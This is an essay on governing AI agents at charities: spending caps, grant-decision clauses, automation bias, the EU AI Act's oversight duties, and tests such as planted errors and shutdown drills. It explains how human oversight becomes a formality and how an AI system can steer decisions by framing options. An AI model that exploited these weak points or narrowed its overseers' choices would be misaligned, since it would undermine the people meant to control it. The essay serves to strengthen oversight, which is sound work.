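The agent can now pay the first invoice. The second would bring the total to $4,000, so it goes to an officer, who is likely to ask what the work will cost altogether. The firm can collect at most $2,000 without a person's approval, down from $20,000. The 30 days should be counted back from each payment, because if the charity counted by calendar month, the agent could pay $2,000 on 31 March and another $2,000 the next day.

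A supplier could still send one invoice every 31 days and collect the full $20,000 in about nine months. The charity can prevent this by also adding up all payments for the same job or contract, however far apart they are. It also needs a limit on the agent's total spending, because a cap on each payee doesn't limit the number of payees. Payments of $2,000 to 2,000 different suppliers would use up the entire budget. A total limit of $40,000 in any 30 days would let the agent handle about 12% of the charity's normal spending and would cap the loss from a serious fault at $40,000 over that period.

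The cap makes it harder to pay ordinary suppliers. A bakery that charges $600 a week would reach $1,800 with its third invoice, and an officer would have to approve the fourth. The charity can avoid this with standing approvals. An officer might approve 26 weekly deliveries at once, for a total of $15,600, which is within her limit. The agent would then pay each invoice that matched the order and refer any that did not.

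The bank or the payment software should enforce these totals, and the agent should not be able to add suppliers or change their bank details. Mondaq's *The Commission Publishes Its Annual Risk Report For 2026*, which advises charities on fraud, lists segregation of duties (having different people handle different stages of a payment) among the basic financial controls. Older wording may need updating to achieve this. 5QLN's draft provides that "no single individual" may initiate, approve and record a transaction. An AI agent is not an individual, so on a literal reading it could do all three. Changing the phrase to "no one person or AI system" would close this gap.

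### A clause that lets the system decide

Some boards will want an AI system to make certain decisions itself, with people able to stop it. If the food charity also gives small emergency grants, its strict rule might be:

> An AI system may recommend whether to make a grant. No grant or refusal takes effect until a named officer has decided the application.

A permissive rule could read:

> An AI system may decide applications for grants of up to $500 under criteria the board has set. It must send each day's decisions to two human reviewers. A decision takes effect after two working days if at least one reviewer has opened the list and neither has objected. Either reviewer may stop any decision, or the whole system, without giving a reason. An applicant who disputes a refusal may have a human decide the application afresh.

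Requiring a reviewer to open the list prevents silence from counting as consent. If both reviewers are on holiday, the grants wait, as they would under the strict rule. This is a weak safeguard, because a reviewer can open the list without reading it, but it does reveal when no reviewer is available. The right to stop the system without giving a reason matters because a reviewer who must first prove an error may hesitate until the money has gone.

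The permissive rule saves time. If the charity gets 300 applications a month and an officer needs ten minutes for each, the strict rule takes 50 hours. Under the permissive rule, checking one in ten would take five hours, plus the time for disputed refusals. With grants capped at $500, the system could pay out at most $150,000 a month, or $15,000 if the board also limited it to 30 grants.

The permissive rule suits an organisation that makes many small, similar decisions under criteria anyone can check, and that can correct a mistake with a later payment. A student travel fund might choose it, or a disaster charity whose applicants lose more from a week's delay than from an occasional wrong award. Either would first have to confirm that the law lets it delegate the choice of recipients. An English charitable trust often cannot delegate that choice without an express power.

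The strict rule suits a women's refuge, an adoption charity or a foundation that makes 20 large grants a year. Their mistakes are hard to reverse, and making good decisions is most of their executives' job. The rule also suits a very small charity, which might have nobody to act as a second reviewer.

One organisation can use both. The food charity could let the system decide on emergency grants while its board kept the power to close a food bank. The charity would be wise to test the permissive rule before adopting it. The Fundraising Regulator recommends testing an AI tool on a small scale, apart from real fundraising, and reporting the findings to the trustees. For three months, the system could make trial decisions on grant applications while an officer continued to make the real ones. The board could then read the cases where they disagreed and judge which was right.

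## Does requiring humans keep humans in charge?

A charity can fully comply with a requirement for human authority while its AI system determines most of what happens. Every officer may be human and a named person may approve each decision, but whether that person really decides anything depends on what she knows and how much time she has.

### How authority passes while every office stays human

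Suppose a food charity has to cut $200,000 from its budget. The chief executive asks an AI system for options, and it suggests closing a food bank, dropping a van route or freezing wages. The board debates these for two hours and closes the food bank. Nobody considers subletting half the warehouse, because it isn't on the list. The board makes a real choice, but only among the options the system gave it.

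An AI system can also supply the reasons for a board's decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without realising it. Similarly, a trustee whose AI-written briefing has a page about rent and one line about the families who use the food bank may give more weight to the rent.

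Finally, the system may produce decisions faster than anyone can review them. Blycha and colleagues cite research finding that human oversight is hardest to scale where a task is easy to do but hard to check. Grant decisions often fit that description. An AI system can write a plausible refusal in seconds, but an officer may need half an hour with the applicant's bank statements to find out whether it is right. As cases pile up, tired reviewers start to approve the system's decisions by reflex.

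Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own control system, answer that people can exercise their judgement in advance. An investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares has decided on those trades, even if software carries them out while she is asleep. Deciding in advance suits invoices from approved suppliers better than hardship grants, where the rules may leave out something important, such as whether an applicant can access their savings.

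### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. A charity's software could easily create the same problem, because approving a recommendation usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean writing an explanation.

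In other recent experiments, the bias appeared but was not very common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists assessed samples and then saw an AI system's suggestion. In about 7% of the results, a pathologist gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one, which is the purest form of automation bias. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect an effect. Overall, the AI system improved the pathologists' performance.

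*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias, or accepting incorrect advice, was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups more often rejected correct advice.

These rates may be too optimistic for a charity. Both experiments counted people who had formed a view and then abandoned it. A grants officer who sees the system's recommendation before she opens the file has no earlier view to defend. The West Point study also did not measure how often people missed a problem that the system failed to flag.

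Some of the most worrying results, however, come from people with little reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the tasks. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work that suited them. An experienced officer who cares about the applicants may therefore do better than the average participant, provided she has time to read the files.

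### Green's objection

Green reviewed 41 laws, official guidance and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, others stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, which most of the evidence suggests they do badly. People follow wrong advice, override good advice, and often trust a system more when its advice comes with an explanation, even if the explanation is wrong.

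His second argument is that the policies can do harm, because officials can adopt a system they would never have trusted alone if a human has to approve each decision. Detroit's police, for example, arrested a man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who, like these officers, are blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

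Green finds the same problem in *State v Loomis*, a 2016 case about a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the program's scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and needs to be good enough for that job if it does. Similarly, if a charity calls its AI system "only advisory" but the advice affects who gets help, the board needs evidence that the advice is sound.

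Defenders of human oversight can point to cases where it works. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better design could help, for instance by having people make a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as something an organisation must design, can divide among several people and should evaluate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work that gives four conditions for an effective overseer. At a charity, this would mean an officer who can change the outcome, can find out what she needs to know, is alert enough to act on her own judgement, and wants to prevent harm. A charity can often supply whichever condition is missing, and Green's evidence does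 not show that doing so would fail.

A more basic reply is that catching errors is only one purpose of a human-authority requirement. It also keeps somebody answerable, even if staff are poor at spotting individual mistakes. This is a good reason to keep humans in these offices, but it does little to justify using an unreliable system just because someone signs off its decisions.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that language models and other general-purpose systems make the problem worse. An officer can judge a narrow tool's result against what she knows of the wider context. A general-purpose system does the analysis that gave her that knowledge, so to check its work properly she would have to spend the time that the charity bought the system to save. That is true if she has to check every decision, but she could still save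 time by checking a few thoroughly.

Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a public agency would have to write a report justifying its use and showing evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to approve the report. A charity has no electorate, but its board could require the same evidence, publish it and let a panel of past applicants comment before the charity started using the system.

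### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more specific than most of the policies Green studied. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
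- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. It does not set a minimum time for a review or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, organisations often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume that is enough.

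These duties apply to charities as well as companies, but only if the system's use is on the Act's high-risk list. A charity in Dublin that used AI to shortlist job applicants would normally be covered, but its use of AI to award grants is less likely to be. The entry for public assistance, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, but only when used "by public authorities or on behalf of public authorities". A charity that gave away its own money would usually fall outside that entry, though one that distributed a council's crisis fund could fall within it. A foundation that funds other organisations would also fall outside it, because the European Commission's *Essential Services* limits the entry to applications from individuals.

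A system stays on the high-risk list even if a person makes the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect" on the classification. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a ride-hailing company whose algorithm sets drivers' pay. People formally oversee the algorithm, but appeals rarely change anything. The guidelines are not binding, and the duties for systems on this list start only on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

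### Ten hours for 600 decisions

An officer at an imaginary charity has ten hours a week to check 600 decisions by an AI system. She could spend one minute on each, or she could spend ten minutes on each of the 60 that are largest or hardest to reverse and let the other 540 through unchecked.

Suppose the system makes 30 mistakes a week, an error rate of 5%, and six of them are among those 60 decisions. A one-minute check catches 20% of mistakes and a ten-minute check catches 80%. A mistake among the 60 does £2,000 of damage, and any other mistake does £100. These figures are assumptions, and a charity would have to measure its own.

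| Average week | One minute on all 600 | Ten minutes on the top 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught among the top 60 | 1.2 of 6 | 4.8 of 6 |
| Mistakes caught among the other 540 | 4.8 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| All mistakes caught | 6 of 30 | 4.8 of 30 |
| Damage prevented | £2,880 of £14,400 | £9,600 of £14,400 |

The quick checks catch slightly more mistakes, but the longer ones prevent more than three times as much damage. This result does not depend much on the assumed detection rates. With these costs, the longer checks prevent more damage if they catch at least 1.2 times the share of mistakes that one-minute checks catch.

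The officer can also overrule the system when it is right, as participants in the West Point study often did. If she reversed 2% of the correct decisions she saw, the one-minute plan would add about 11 mistakes a week while removing six, and the ten-minute plan would add about one.

The better plan breaks the strict rule that an officer must decide every grant application. The one-minute plan formally complies but lets 24 of the 30 mistakes through. To comply and also check properly, the charity would need 100 hours of officers' time or a limit of 60 decisions a week. Blycha and colleagues suggest something similar for AI agents: if an agent refers too many cases for people to review, its authority should shrink. Otherwise, people usually respond to a backlog by reviewing each case faster.

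A charity that chooses the ten-minute plan should say openly that it has delegated the other 540 decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such a mixture, with human approval for high-value cases and vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest. The definition of "hardest to reverse" matters because even a £50 food voucher may belong among the 60 if the applicant has nothing to eat that weekend.

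The officer should also check some of the decisions she would otherwise let through. If she spent one of her ten hours each week on six chosen at random from the 540, she would check 300 in a 50-week year and find about 11 mistakes. This would prevent little damage directly, but if most of the mistakes involved self-employed applicants, the charity could correct the fault for all self-employed applicants.

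### Evidence that people still decide

The rate at which reviewers reject the system's recommendations is the easiest thing to measure, but it is hard to interpret. An officer who rejects 1% may be approving recommendations without reading them, or the system may be very good. Green cites European guidance that treats near-constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. He objects that if a system needs frequent overrides, its owner should improve it or stop using it. A target for rejections would also encourage staff to overrule good recommendations.

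The time an officer spends reviewing applications can help show whether she read them. If the software shows that she approved 40 in six minutes, she did not read them. A long review is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have left the file open while doing something else.

When a person must approve an AI system's recommendations, the reasons she records can show whether she added anything to them, such as information from a call to an applicant's landlord. She could invent the call, so a board member could read 20 of these records each quarter and check a few of the calls.

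Planting errors directly tests whether an officer notices the system's mistakes. Someone else adds invented applications with wrong recommendations to her queue, and the payment software blocks any that she approves. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The errors should resemble ones the system makes, because a misspelt name is too easy to spot. Staff should know that the tests happen but not when.

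Small tests measure an officer's detection rate only roughly. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, while catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to roughly 50% to 70%. The test result would also help explain why the officer in the earlier example rejects only 1% of recommendations. The system is probably good if she catches most planted errors, but nobody is checking it if she catches hardly any.

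None of these tests would reveal that the system had left a good option off the list. To check for this, the charity could hide the system's advice on a sample of cases until an officer or the board had reached a provisional view. If people often propose something the system's list left out, they are still contributing ideas. If they nearly always drop their own proposal once they see the system's, the board should find out whether they do so because the system's reasons are better or only because they are well written.

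A charity could also switch the system off for a week each year. Staff could not make 600 careful decisions in that time, but they should be able to find the urgent cases, apply the criteria and make payments. If they cannot, the trustees have little real power to stop the system. The charity should choose a quiet week and have the system ready to restart if families would otherwise go without food.

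### Who would notice a breach?

If the officer stops reading files and approves whatever the system recommends, the families who get grants have no reason to complain, and those who are refused see the same letter as before. The accounts still balance. An auditor who checks whether somebody with authority approved each payment will find that the officer did.

The officer knows that she barely reviews the system's recommendations, but she would have to report herself. Her manager may suspect this and also be pleased that the backlog has gone. Trustees have a duty of oversight, but the same system may have drafted the reports they read. Regulators usually wait for a complaint. In the European Union, a refused applicant might learn from the required notice that a high-risk system helped decide her case, but she would not learn from it that the officer looked at her case for four seconds.

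Somebody outside the grants team should receive the software's logs, which would show whether staff were approving its recommendations without checking them carefully. A small charity could swap reviewers with a neighbouring one, with each sending the other a sample of approval times, written reasons and test results every few months, as long as applicants' personal data was protected. The outside reviewer should report to the trustees rather than the chief executive, who may have promised savings that careful checking would reduce.

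### What would lead a board to repeal the rule?

A board can easily see what human review costs. If the charity pays officers £20 an hour, spending ten minutes checking each of the week's 600 decisions costs £2,000, or £104,000 a year. The damage that review prevents does not appear in the accounts. A charity that requires human review may therefore look wasteful next to a similar charity that has dropped the requirement, especially to donors who compare running costs.

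The financial case for full review also gets weaker as AI systems improve. Under the earlier assumptions, full review prevents £11,520 of damage a week, which easily justifies its cost. If a better system made a tenth as many mistakes, full review would prevent only £1,152 a week and cost more than it saved. The officer would also find mistakes much less often, making it harder for her to stay alert.

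The board could save most of what repeal would save by amending the strict rule to allow checks on only the top 60 decisions. Those checks cost £200 a week and, with the better system, would still prevent £960 of damage. People would keep control of the system's criteria and the power to stop it.

The board may find it cheaper still to keep the rule and cut the officer's hours from 100 to ten, then to two. Nobody has to propose a repeal, and the charity can keep telling donors that a human makes every decision. Its governing documents could make this harder by setting a minimum review time per decision and requiring the board to review the latest results from tests with planted errors before voting on any reduction.
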